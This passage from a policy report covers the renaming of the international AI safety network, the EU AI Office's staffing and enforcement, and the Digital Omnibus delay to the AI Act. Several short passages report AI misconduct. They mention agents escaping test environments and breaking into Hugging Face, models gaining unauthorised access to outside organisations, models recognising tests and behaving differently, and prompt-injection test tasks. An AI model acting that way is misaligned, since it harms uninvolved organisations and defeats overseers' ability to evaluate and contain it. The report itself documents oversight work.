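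A second founding document shows the same shift. In the *Joint Statement on Risk Assessment of Advanced AI Systems* (2024), members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes called the challenges of assessing AI's risks "core to the mission". Fifteen months later, they listed as an open question whether evaluators should use risk models, which are explicit theories of how a measured ability could lead to harm in the real world. The question was sensible, since some evaluations, such as scoring a model on a public benchmark, do not try to measure risk, but it meant that risk, once core to the mission, had become an optional part of the method.

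### What the Network tested and published

The Network ran three joint tests in its first eight months, all before the renaming. The first was a pilot on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, described in NIST's fact sheet for the Network's launch. It covered academic knowledge, hallucinations (made-up answers) and multilingual ability, so it was only loosely related to danger. The second, in February 2025, examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages, according to *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) from Australia's Department of Industry.

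The third test covered AI agents, and the members published it under both names. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) announced the results in July as the work of AI safety institutes. The full report, *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), came out in January under the new name.

Two models acted as agents with simulated tools on 79 tasks about fraud and 79 about leaks of sensitive information, in English and eight other languages. In some tasks the user directly asked for something harmful, such as a fake passport. In others an attacker had hidden instructions in a file, or a harmless request contained a trap, such as a password in one of a batch of posts to be published. Two other models judged whether the agent had behaved safely, and human annotators checked the verdicts. The British institute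 led a separate strand on cybersecurity. The testers were more interested in learning how to test agents than in the scores. Seah and colleagues still describe the exercise as "agentic safety" testing.

After San Diego, the members published eight areas of agreement and five open questions ahead of the New Delhi summit in February 2026. The areas of agreement included clear objectives, repeatable methods and honest reporting of uncertainty. The members published the guide in July, when they met in Seoul. It is for outside evaluators who test models for businesses and governments, and it covers automated tests, in which software, often another model, does the grading. The guide explains how to choose an existing benchmark and how to get a model to show what it can do. It advises evaluators to tune their prompts on one part of the questions, typically 70 to 80 percent, and to report results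 only from a separate part that they have not looked at. It also covers models that cheat or that behave differently when they recognise a test.

The members left out red teaming, tests of agents, studies of how much AI helps a person do harm, and propensity evaluations, which measure how likely a model is to behave in a certain way. These tests are closest to the founders' worries about misuse and loss of control. The members may have only postponed them, because they expected new evaluators to start with automated tests and said they might cover the other kinds later. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) names agents as the next priority.

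Individual members stayed closer to the old subjects. The Canadian institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by ISED, the ministry that houses the institute, assumes that evaluators hold test questions about making weapons and conducting cyberattacks, and advises them to share these only with vetted recipients.

Neither the February text nor the July guide covers the risks of AI-generated content, one of the Network's founding subjects. At the launch in 2024, governments and foundations committed more than $11 million to research on these risks, which include fraud and sexual images of children. Australia and Canada led work on a research agenda for the subject, which the Network published in Vancouver.

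### Who kept the word, and in which language

Most members did not follow the Network's example at home.

| Network member | Name of its body in late 2026 | "Safety" in the name |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | Japan AI Safety Institute | Kept |
| South Korea | Korea AI Safety Institute | Kept |
| Singapore | Singapore AI Safety Institute | Kept |
| Canada | Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute | Kept |
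| Australia | Australian AI Safety Institute | Chosen for an institute founded after the Network |
| European Union | European AI Office | Never had it, though one of its units is the Safety Unit |
| France | INESIA | "Sécurité" since its founding |
| United Kingdom | AI Security Institute | Dropped in February 2025 |
| United States | Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence | Dropped in June 2025 |

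Kenya joined the Network without an institute to name.

France's INESIA is hard to classify by name because *sécurité* can mean either "safety" or "security". *Sécurité routière* is road safety, and *sécurité nationale* is national security. French also has *sûreté*, but it means protection against hostile acts in aviation and accident prevention in the nuclear industry. UK AISI translates the last part of INESIA's name as "AI Evaluation and Security", yet the Canadian institute's French name, *Institut canadien de la sécurité de l'intelligence artificielle*, uses the same noun for what its English name calls "safety". France announced INESIA two weeks before the British renaming, so "security" in the translated name is not evidence that France copied Britain. The case for calling INESIA a security body rests on its stated purpose and its place in government.

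The name could have caused a similar problem in Japanese, because *anzen*, the ordinary word for safety, is also the first half of *anzen hoshō*, national security. The founders of J-AISI avoided this by writing the English word "safety" in Japanese script. But their definition of AI safety includes security, so readers cannot tell from the name alone what the institute works on.

Korean has separate words for safety (*anjeon*), national security (*anbo*) and the protection of systems and information (*boan*). The Korean institute has had *anjeon* in its name since it was founded, and its director, Kim Myung-joo, uses the word broadly in an interview by 김 (2026), *김명주 AI안전연구소장 "AI 위험은 이제 시작, 쓰지 않은 사람도 피해자 된다"*. He spoke about agents that delete files or spend money without approval, and about people harmed by AI they never used. He also wanted other countries to recognise Korean test results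 so that companies would not have to repeat the tests abroad. The institute has had this commercial aim since it opened under the same name.

### Loyalty, accuracy or protection

The Network's members may have changed its name to please Washington. The timing fits, since Vice President J.D. Vance dismissed "hand-wringing about safety" at the Paris summit in February 2025 (Tech Brew, 2025), and Britain renamed its institute days later. In an article about a G7 statement on AI and prosperity, Lawfare attributes a wider shift in democracies' focus from AI's risks to its benefits mainly to the Trump administration's influence. US CAISI's stated aims in the Network are to "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence", according to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026). The July guide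 also builds on a draft American guide.

But the other members did not adopt those aims. The Network's own account of the same consensus contains nothing about American values or authoritarian influence, and the guide also draws on British and Singaporean work. The United States does not appear among the participants in the second and third joint tests, and it gave up the leadership just as the Network took the supposedly pro-American name. Governments eager to please Washington could have renamed their own institutes, which would have been more visible, but most did not. American pressure probably helped make "safety" an awkward word, but the evidence that it directed the Network's work is much weaker.

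CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science*, from a civil-society project on digital policy, takes the name more literally, as a commitment to rigorous and comparable ways of evaluating capabilities and risks. The network's earlier work supports this reading. Ten months before San Diego, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) already gave the members' goal as advancing "the science of AI evaluation", and all three joint tests mainly concerned evaluation methods. But the new name fits the recent work so well partly because the members have stopped emphasising risk assessment and AI-generated content. In 2024 it would have left out much of what they did.

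A duller name may also protect the work by giving politicians less to attack. The German Marshall Fund's *Can the Transatlantic Community Align on AI Safety?* lists continued American membership of the renamed Network among the federal government's AI safety measures. US CAISI hosted the San Diego meeting, and the July guide cites a joint American and British paper on reading test transcripts. However, American representatives had also attended the Vancouver meeting, according to Australia's Department of Industry. The Network still had its old name then, although Lutnick had renamed the American institute a month earlier, so the word "safety" alone had not driven the Americans out. If members did hope to protect the work by changing the name, they also narrowed the public description of its purpose.

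Accuracy is the best supported of these explanations, though it explains the choice of the new words better than the removal of "safety". Britain had itself dropped "safety" and was about to lead the group, which is probably enough to explain why it pushed for the change.

### How much weight a name deserves

Under the rule used for the American and British institutes, the Network narrowly counts as having drifted. Its stated purpose has moved from reducing harm to supporting adoption, the change has lasted a year, and its published work is mixed. This judgment is based on the Network's texts and tests, so it would be the same if the members had kept the old name. Britain's institute also dropped "safety" from its name but kept most of its mission.

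A new name is useful mainly because it shows what message a government wanted to send at the time, and because it gives a reason to compare the mandates before and after the change. It should not change the rating of any indicator by itself. An unchanged name deserves no more trust, because ministers can give an institute new work without renaming it.

New names can also mislead readers about the past. On 1 June 2026, Australia's industry department updated its web pages on the joint tests of February and July 2025. The pages now attribute both tests to the Network under a name it did not yet have. NIST credits the founding of the Network in November 2024 to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which was then called the US AI Safety Institute. Anyone who relied on these pages could conclude that neither name had ever included "safety".

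## The EU AI Office: a mission fixed in law

The EU AI Office never had "safety" in its name, so nobody could signal a new direction by removing the word. Its mission is also harder to change than those of the American and British institutes, because its main safety tasks come from the AI Act, which only the European Parliament and the member states' governments, acting together, can amend. But the Act does not specify how many people carry out those tasks or how quickly the European Commission, the EU's executive, uses its powers against a company.

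### Promoter and regulator from the start

The Office is part of the European Commission's directorate for digital policy, not a separate agency, and works under that directorate's annual plan. In the preamble to its January 2024 decision founding the Office, the Commission described the coming AI Act as one of several measures with the "twin objective of promoting the uptake of AI and of addressing the risks". The Office's tasks covered both aims. Enforcing the Act came first, and the "additional tasks" included working with startups and helping other Commission departments use AI.

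The AI Office's first staff came from an existing unit. Kroet reports in *AI Office set-up announced, Lucilla Sioli to be in charge* that the Commission restructured its AI team in mid-2024 and put Sioli, its director for AI and digital industry, in charge. The office started with five units and had added a sixth, on health and life science, by the spring of 2026. Two units do most of the enforcement. Regulation and Compliance handles the Act in general, and AI Safety handles the most capable models. The other four deal mainly with research, innovation and the use of AI.

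The Office splits staff roughly evenly between the two jobs. Of its 145 staff, 34 work in the compliance unit and 38 in the safety unit, according to a Commission official cited in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). About half the staff do other work.

The Office has taken on more promotional work since its founding. The European Commission's web page *European AI Office* lists a 2025 action plan for economic growth through AI and a 2025 strategy for getting more European firms to use it. The page puts the development and adoption of trustworthy AI first and protection from risks second, whereas the founding decision put enforcement first. But the page's list of tasks still begins with the AI Act, and both aims date from 2024. The Office's stated purpose therefore counts as unchanged on the scale used for the American and British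 institutes.

### How the Office supervises the most capable models

From 2 August 2025, companies that provide general-purpose AI models had to obey the Act's rules for such models. The Commission could not enforce those rules until 2 August 2026, which gave companies a year to adapt.

Every provider must document its model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the content used in training. Providers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce "systemic risks", meaning risks of large-scale harm. The examples in the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights. This list includes loss of control, which US CAISI's list omits, and fundamental rights, which cover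 most of the work on bias that UK AISI gave up.

Supervision starts before a model is on the market. A company must notify the Commission as soon as it knows it is developing one of the most advanced models. It must then show how it meets its duties, which most of the relevant companies do through the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice.

The Office drew up the voluntary Code with developers, scientists and other experts. It turns the Act's broad duties into procedures, in three chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. Companies that sign it commit to writing down how they will assess and limit those risks, and to reporting to the Office on each model.

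By mid-September 2025, 27 companies had signed the Code, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. They include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. X signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. The Commission has promised signatories more trust and told the others to expect more questions, and more detailed ones, according to *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026).

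The next step is a technical compliance dialogue, in which the Office's specialists discuss a company's risk assessments with the company's staff and suggest improvements. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls these dialogues "a first tool of choice" and adds that in this respect "nothing changes in August". The Office may use its formal powers if dialogue is not enough.

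| Power | What the Commission can do | Publicly known use by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Information request (Article 91) | Demand technical documents, training summaries and reports on models | Yes, from 24 August |
| Evaluation (Article 92) | Test a model, with access to its source code if necessary | None |
| Corrective measures (Article 93) | Require a company to comply, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model | None |
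| Fine (Article 101) | Charge up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | None |

The Commission can order an evaluation if a company's answers are insufficient, or if the Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts, alerts it to a systemic risk. It can appoint panel members to do the testing. Before it demands corrective measures, it may hold another dialogue with the company. If the company offers to fix the problem, the Commission can make that commitment legally binding and close the case. Christoph compares this to EU competition cases, which often end the same way.

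For Alphabet, Google's parent company, the maximum fine would exceed €9 billion. The Commission's power to demand access to models matters as much as the fines. UK AISI had no legal remedy when it lost access to new models in September 2026, whereas the Commission could have demanded access and fined a company that refused.

### Two years to reach the planned size

In May 2024 the Commission planned an Office of 140 people and still had to recruit about 80. By the autumn of 2025 the Office had just over 125 and hoped to hire another 35 by the end of the year. It missed that target, and in June 2026 Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technological sovereignty, told a member of the European Parliament that the Office had more than 140 staff. She added that over 40 worked in the safety unit, most with technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity (Pisonero Hernández,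 *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*).

Other counts of the safety unit's staff are slightly lower. The official who spoke to Soares in July put the number at 38, and *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) puts it at 36. UK AISI, which has no law to enforce, is much larger, with more than 100 technical staff.

Transformer found several reasons for the slow hiring. Advertised salaries ran from about $55,000 to $120,000, while technical staff at leading AI companies can earn millions. Recruitment took months, and some candidates accepted other jobs while they waited. Only EU citizens could apply, and officials felt pressure to balance nationalities. UK AISI could hire from nearly anywhere and pay above normal civil service rates. It started with £100 million, compared with €46.5 million for the Office. At least two of the Office's staff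 left for UK AISI in 2025, although the Office had also recruited from it.

The senior posts took longest to fill. The safety unit had no head from the Office's launch in June 2024 until December 2025, when the Commission chose Matthieu Delescluse, an official with two decades of experience in digital policy, according to *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office* (Bertuzzi, 2025). Applications for the post of lead scientific adviser closed in December 2024, but the Commission did not announce its choice, the Oxford computer scientist Alessandro Abate, until the summer of 2026. Both posts were therefore vacant when the duties on model providers began in August 2025. Abate is to advise on innovation and adoption as well as on testing, which reflects the Office's double mission.

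The Commission has asked for 38 more posts to handle enforcement. Even if all of them went to the safety and compliance units, the two units would have 110 people in total. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, had called for at least 200. Pour Demain, a think tank that Christoph cites, recommended at least 160 by 2030 for supervising general-purpose models alone. The gap is wide, even though such groups tend to ask for more than they expect to get. We rate money and staff as mixed because the Office has grown more slowly than its duties.

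### The first four months of enforcement

The Office gained these powers just after the kind of accident they were meant to address. In July 2026 an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. An Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Brando Benifei, who had helped steer the Act through Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company's blog post. In *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, written for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, 高 (2026) reported that Benifei urged the Office to use its powers more actively.

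The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after it gained the power to do so. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers in the EU, described supervision until then as "very cooperative" in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In the new letters, the Office assumed that companies had used their one-year grace period to prepare, and it asked extra questions of those whose models carry systemic risk.

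Virkkunen described the questions in an interview for Euractiv's *EXCLUSIF : L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission asked how companies stop people, or an AI, from stealing a model, how much access they give to outside testers, and how they monitor a model's use after release. Some developers received no security questions because the Office had already been in close dialogue with them. Separately, the Commission asked more than 30 companies about copyright, including those that had ignored its informal enquiries. A company that does not reply can expect a second request and then a fine.

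Public statements became sharper in September. A Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026). He added that the Commission could recall a model in an extreme case. In October, Virkkunen confirmed that OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies had received binding requests (Inside IT, *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken*, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the Office judged these insufficient, according to a Euronews report cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026).

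Both companies received further questions in November, some of them suggested by the Scientific Panel. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the companies had to list every case in which a model had broken out of containment, state whether it had affected the EU, and explain what they had changed since. Uuk (2026) writes in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. By the end of the year, the European regulator and the British institute were investigating much the same questions about loss of control.

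#### Does the Act cover a model that escapes during testing?

Lawyers disagree about whether the Commission could punish either company for the July incidents. The Act generally exempts research and testing before a model's release, and both escapes happened during tests. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) treats the two cases as the first test of the law's scope.

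The Commission can argue that legislators cannot have meant to exclude everything that happens before release, because companies must notify it of their most advanced models while still developing them. It can also point out that the harm occurred outside the laboratory, on the systems of organisations that had not agreed to take part. But a duty to notify is much narrower than a duty to prevent escapes, and a court could well read the exemption literally. In that case the Office could still ask how a company contains its released models, but it might have no power over accidents with unreleased ones, which are often more capable.

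### Prudence or reluctance?

Officials defend the order in which they use their tools, and told Soares that they intended to maintain a "constructive dialogue" with providers. This is practical for a safety unit of about 40 people, because companies that cooperate will explain things that investigators would need months to find out. A binding promise to fix a fault may also come sooner than a fine that a company challenges in court for years.

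The Commission's record with the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, gives some reason for patience. Christoph says the Commission opened formal proceedings against X within months of the law's main duties taking effect, and then against TikTok, Meta and others, but fined nobody in the first year. Platforms still took the law more seriously. In May 2026 he suggested that early information requests would show determination on AI too, and the Office did send them promptly. But he had hoped for routine requests to every signatory of the Code. The Office was more selective with its security questions and sent them only after two serious incidents.

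Critics fear that if the Office uses its powers gently at first, it will keep doing so. Before the powers took effect, researchers and campaigners wrote to the Commission's leaders asking them to act "with confidence and resolve". Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organisations behind the letter, told Soares that the first three to six months were likely to "set the tone for years". She wanted the Office to concentrate its few staff on the handful of companies with the most capable models.

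Voss, a party colleague of the Commission's president, said in the autumn that enforcement was "not on the level" he would like (quoted in Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*). The newsletter also summarises a New York Times investigation, which found that worries about competitiveness, as well as shortages of staff and money, had slowed the Act's implementation. If worries about competitiveness are partly responsible, the Office's second mission may be weakening its first, even though it has had both since its founding.

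The lack of fines after four months proves little, given how long the platform cases took. The signatories of an open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk summarised in November, made a more serious criticism. They included the AI researcher Stuart Russell, and they pointed out that the most demanding duties rest on what companies declare about themselves. They asked the EU to build the means to check those declarations. So far, companies have answered the Commission's requests with more declarations. The Office can now demand access to models and run its own tests, but it has not announced any evaluations under these powers. Because some models can detect when they are being tested, a company may report reassuring results in good faith and still be wrong.

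The Office's timing so far looks more like prudence than reluctance, because it moved within weeks and asked about the right risks. It is too early to tell whether it is being prudent or reluctant about checking the answers. An evaluation of an OpenAI or Anthropic model in 2027 would largely answer the critics, but a third round of letters after another escape would support them.

### What a law can and cannot protect

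The legal basis protects the Office's tasks and powers well. A European commissioner could not cancel the supervision of systemic risks by announcement, the way Lutnick could give the American institute a new purpose. When the EU amended the Act in 2026 through the Digital Omnibus, legislators postponed the rules on high-risk AI systems but kept the Office's powers over general-purpose models and gave it more AI systems to supervise.

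The Office's independence is much less secure than its mission. Under the Act, the Commission as a whole has the power to impose fines, while the Office investigates and helps prepare the decisions. Politicians responsible for Europe's technology industry can therefore hold back a case the safety unit wants to pursue. The Commission can also revise its 2024 decision without a vote in Parliament, and could reorganise the units or move staff between them. An independent agency would be better protected against this, although British ministers have at least as much control over UK AISI.

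The Act also does not oblige the Commission to punish anyone. It sets out what companies must do and what the Commission *may* do if they fail, so the Commission could keep talking to a company indefinitely without breaking the law. The Office's priorities can also shift without breaching the Act. At a meeting in November 2026, the Office briefed its advisory forum on enforcement, innovation, a law on children and a cybersecurity plan, according to the European Commission's *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second meeting*. All four are legitimate work for the Office, and no article of the Act fixes how much time each should get.

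The easiest way to weaken the safety work without changing the law is to limit its budget. The founding decision staffed the office at first largely by moving officials within the directorate, "in the light of budgetary constraints". The 38 additional enforcement posts depend on the EU's 2027 budget. If the member states and Parliament refuse to fund them, the Commission will keep all the powers it gained in August but will have about 40 safety specialists to supervise the world's most capable models.

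## The EU's Digital Omnibus and the campaign to delay the AI Act

On 27 July 2026, six days before the AI Act's main rules on high-risk AI systems were due to apply, an amending law called the Digital Omnibus on AI postponed them until December 2027 or later. The Act uses "high-risk" for systems used where errors can seriously harm people, such as in hiring, credit, policing or medical devices. The amending law kept the duties for the most capable models in place and gave the AI Office more AI systems to supervise. The companies that campaigned for a delay had asked for a pause on both the high-risk rules and the duties for the most capable models.

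### From the Draghi report to "stop the clock"

The campaign drew on *The Future of European Competitiveness*, a September 2024 report that was mostly about other subjects. Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, wrote it at the Commission's request. He argued that Europe had fallen behind the United States in productivity largely because it had missed out on digital technology, and he called for huge investment and lighter regulation. He counted around 100 EU laws on technology and more than 270 regulators active in digital networks.

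EU leaders took up the part about regulation. The Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence*, a press release on the adoption of the Omnibus, traces the Omnibus to Draghi's report, a similar one by the former Italian prime minister Enrico Letta, and a November 2024 declaration in Budapest that called for a "simplification revolution". From February 2025 the Commission proposed a series of "omnibus" packages, each amending several laws at once. By mid-2026 it had proposed ten, on subjects from farming to chemicals, and the AI bill was part of the seventh. The bill therefore began as part of a general programme to cut red tape, before the high-risk rules had applied to anyone.

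In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw its proposed AI liability directive of 2022, the first AI measure it dropped, because it saw no prospect of agreement. The directive would have helped people sue over harm done by AI. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems, and in some cases could have presumed that a company's fault had caused the harm. Axel Voss, who was steering the proposal through Parliament, objected. A revised law on defective products, which applies from 9 December 2026, does cover software, but it compensates people only for injury, damaged property and lost data, so it does not help a job applicant rejected by a biased system.

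On 3 July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML, BNP Paribas, Carrefour, Philips and the French AI developer Mistral, asked the Commission to "stop the clock" for two years on the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, then due in August 2026, and for general-purpose models, due within a month. They complained that the rules were unclear and overlapping, and wanted time to prepare and to let the EU simplify the Act further. Unlike a pause for preparation alone, a pause for simplification means that the rules may change before anyone has to obey them.

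The Commission refused, and its spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters the next day, "There is no pause." Within a week, the digital-rights network EDRi brought together about 50 civil-society organisations, academics and other experts to urge the Commission to defend the Act against pressure to simplify it.

The Commission kept its promise not to delay the duties for general-purpose models, and those duties took effect in August 2025. But less than five months after making the promise, it gave in to calls to delay the rules for high-risk systems. Draghi had joined those calls in September, recommending that the EU pause that stage of the Act until it better understood the drawbacks.

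### The argument from missing standards

The best argument for a delay was practical. The AI Act states its requirements for high-risk systems in general terms, such as an "appropriate" level of accuracy. European standards organisations were supposed to turn these into technical specifications, known as harmonised standards. If a company follows such a standard, regulators presume that it complies with the law. But the standards were late, and many member states were late in setting up the authorities that would supervise companies. The preamble to the final law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026), gives both delays as reasons for the new dates.

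Applying the rules on time would have been hardest on the companies that tried to follow them. Without a standard, a small company has to guess what level of accuracy a regulator will accept, and may have to redo the work when the standard appears. In a country with no authority in place, it has no regulator to ask for guidance, and competitors that ignore the rules face no enforcement.

However, harmonised standards are optional. Companies can show in other ways that they meet the requirements, so the lack of standards made compliance more expensive but not impossible. Public bodies also caused part of the problem by preparing late, and a government that does this can create its own grounds for postponement. In May 2026, three months before the rules were due, the European Commission's *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation* still described the Commission's guidelines on which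 systems count as high-risk as "upcoming".

The argument was much weaker for general-purpose models. The Code of Practice came out a week after the companies' letter and served much of the purpose of a standard, and Mistral, which had signed the letter, signed the Code as well. This is probably the main reason the rules on frontier models survived. Those rules also applied before the Commission drafted its bill, and politicians find it harder to suspend duties that companies are already carrying out than to postpone future ones.

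### How the bill changed on its way to becoming law

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), published on 19 November, tied the start of the high-risk rules to a Commission decision that enough standards and guidance were available. The rules would apply six months after that decision to stand-alone systems, such as hiring software, and twelve months after it to AI in regulated products, such as lifts and toys. If the Commission never made the decision, the rules would still apply from 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively.

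The Commission also wanted to end companies' duty to ensure their staff understand AI, and to have governments encourage such training instead. It proposed dropping public registration for systems used in high-risk areas but considered low-risk by their makers. It also proposed loosening the conditions under which companies may use sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, to check a system for bias.

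The European Commission called these amendments "technical in nature" and carried out no impact assessment. It estimated the possible savings at €297 million to €433 million, less than one euro per person in the EU. It also expected no change in the Act's effect on fundamental rights, since the requirements for high-risk systems would stay the same. Their text would stay the same, but they would not protect people until they applied.

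#### Fixed dates and a new ban

The member states' governments agreed their position on 13 March 2026 and Parliament followed on 26 March. Both rejected tying the start of the rules to the standards and instead fixed the Commission's latest possible starting dates as the actual ones. Parliament wanted predictability and legal certainty, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*. Companies can now plan for a known date, and the Commission cannot prolong the wait by finding the standards inadequate. But the rules can no longer start early, so even if the standards are ready at the beginning of 2027, companies will still have most of the year before they must comply.

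In other respects both institutions made the bill more protective. According to the Council of the EU's *Council Agrees Position to Streamline Rules on Artificial Intelligence*, the governments restored the registration duty and the condition that companies use sensitive data only where strictly necessary. Both institutions also added a ban on "nudifier" systems, which make sexual images of real people without their consent. These had come into wide use since the EU passed the AI Act.

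#### The dispute over regulated products

Negotiators had hoped to finish in late April, but the talks failed over the list of product safety laws in the Act's first annex, as Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* explains. Parliament wanted lighter AI Act duties for products that other EU laws already regulate, such as medical devices, radio equipment and toys. The governments had asked only for Commission guidance on how manufacturers could avoid doing the same work twice.

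On 7 May, after nine hours of talks, the two sides compromised. They removed machinery from the AI Act's direct scope and required the Commission to write equivalent AI requirements into the separate law on machinery. For the other products, the Commission may limit an AI Act requirement only where the law covering that product protects people at least as well.

The provisional deal helped machinery manufacturers and sellers of business software more than the largest AI developers, which kept every duty they had as makers of general-purpose models. The critics' view that Europe was "caving in to Big Tech", reported in Reuters' *EU countries, lawmakers clinch provisional deal on watered-down AI rules* (2026), is therefore only partly right.

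Parliament approved the deal on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. In March it had adopted its own position by 569 to 45, with 23 abstentions, so support fell from 89 percent of those taking part to 65 percent. The governments approved the deal on 29 June, and the law appeared in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette, on 24 July.

The two members who had led the bill through Parliament described it differently, and both descriptions fit parts of the final text. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish conservative, said that "we are pressing the pause button on the AI Act", as quoted in the European Parliament's *AI Act*. Michael McNamara, an Irish liberal, spoke of extending some timelines while "preserving the AI Act's architecture".

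### The Act before and after

| Subject | Before the Omnibus | After the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone high-risk systems | Duties from 2 August 2026 | Duties from 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | Duties from 2 August 2027 | Duties from 2 August 2028 |
| Machinery | Directly under the AI Act | Under machinery law, with equivalent AI requirements due by 2 August 2028 |
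| AI that counts as a "safety component" of a product | Broader definition | Excludes AI used only for convenience or performance, unless its failure would endanger people |
| AI literacy | Companies must ensure that staff have sufficient knowledge | Companies must support staff in learning, with no set level to reach |
| Smaller firms | Simpler paperwork and lower fines for small and medium-sized firms | Many of these reliefs also for "small mid-caps" |
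| Systems that makers judge low-risk | Public registration | Public registration, with less information |
| Sensitive data for checking bias | Makers of high-risk systems may use it | Other makers and users may too, where strictly necessary |
| Banned practices | Eight, including emotion recognition at work | Two more from 2 December 2026: sexual images of real people without consent, and child sexual abuse material |
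| Machine-readable marking of AI content | From 2 August 2026 | The same, but from 2 December 2026 for systems already on sale |
| General-purpose models | Duties since August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 | No change |
| AI Office's supervision of AI systems | Systems that a developer builds on its own general-purpose model | Also systems from the same corporate group, and AI in very large platforms and search engines |

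The right-hand column follows the Official Journal because some official summaries contain mistakes. The Council of the EU, for example, says makers of existing systems have three extra months to mark AI content, but the law gives them four. Its *Timeline* lists December 2027 as the deadline for countries to open their regulatory sandboxes, where companies test AI under official supervision, but the legal deadline is 2 August 2027.

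The delay to the high-risk rules will end on the new dates unless legislators vote again. The weaker literacy duty, the narrower definition of a safety component and the relief for mid-sized firms have no end date.

The amendments reduce the maximum fine for most breaches by small mid-caps. These are firms with fewer than 750 employees and either a turnover of up to €150 million or a balance sheet of up to €129 million, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*. The maximum used to be €15 million or 3 percent of turnover, whichever was higher, and is now whichever is lower. For a firm with a turnover of €150 million, it falls from €15 million to €4.5 million. The reduction does not apply to the banned practices, for which the higher maximum remains.

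The new bans prohibit companies from selling a system that is designed to make such images, or one that can foreseeably and repeatedly produce them and lacks reasonable safeguards. A developer that takes adequate precautions is not liable just because a determined user gets around them, but it must correct any misuse it learns of. Users break the ban only if they make the images on purpose.

### What a seller of CV-screening software owed on 2 August 2026

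Suppose a company launched a new program on 2 August 2026 that sorts job applications and ranks the candidates. Recruitment is one of the Act's high-risk areas. Under the original dates, the company would have needed all of the following before its first sale:

- a process for finding and reducing risks, such as the program ranking women lower than equally qualified men;
- training and test data that it had examined for bias and tried to correct;
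- technical documents, automatic logs, and instructions that employers could understand;
- a design that lets a recruiter oversee the program and overrule its rankings;
- suitable accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity;
- a quality management system, a formal assessment that the program met the requirements, and an entry in the EU's public database.

The company could have done the assessment itself, without an outside inspector. Its customers would also have had duties, including telling applicants that a high-risk system was being used to help decide on their applications.

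After the Omnibus, the company and its customers do not have to meet these requirements until 2 December 2027. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) lists employment among the postponed areas, along with education, credit assessment and law enforcement, but warns companies against treating the law as a broad pause. The company must still help its staff learn about AI, and it must not build in emotion recognition to judge candidates in video interviews. Applicants who talk to a chatbot must know that it is one. EU data protection law still limits fully automated decisions about people, and discrimination in hiring is still illegal.

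But a rejected applicant would have trouble using those older laws, because a discrimination case requires some evidence that the program treated her group worse. The AI Act would have required the company to look for such a pattern and keep records of what it found, but the Omnibus delayed that requirement until December 2027. The company may use sensitive data to test for bias now, because that part of the Omnibus already applies, but the Act does not yet require it to test.

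Another rule could extend the delay for some products. The Act covers a high-risk system that was on the market before the starting date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. This originally exempted systems launched before 2 August 2026. It now also exempts those launched in the following 16 months, and companies can keep selling the same versions after December 2027 without meeting the requirements. Systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design does not change.

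The effect of the exemption depends on what regulators count as a significant change. Most AI companies update their products often, so many products will probably lose the exemption within a year or two. But companies now have a reason to launch before the deadline and to avoid significant changes afterwards, even changes that would make a product fairer.

### More work and more power for the AI Office

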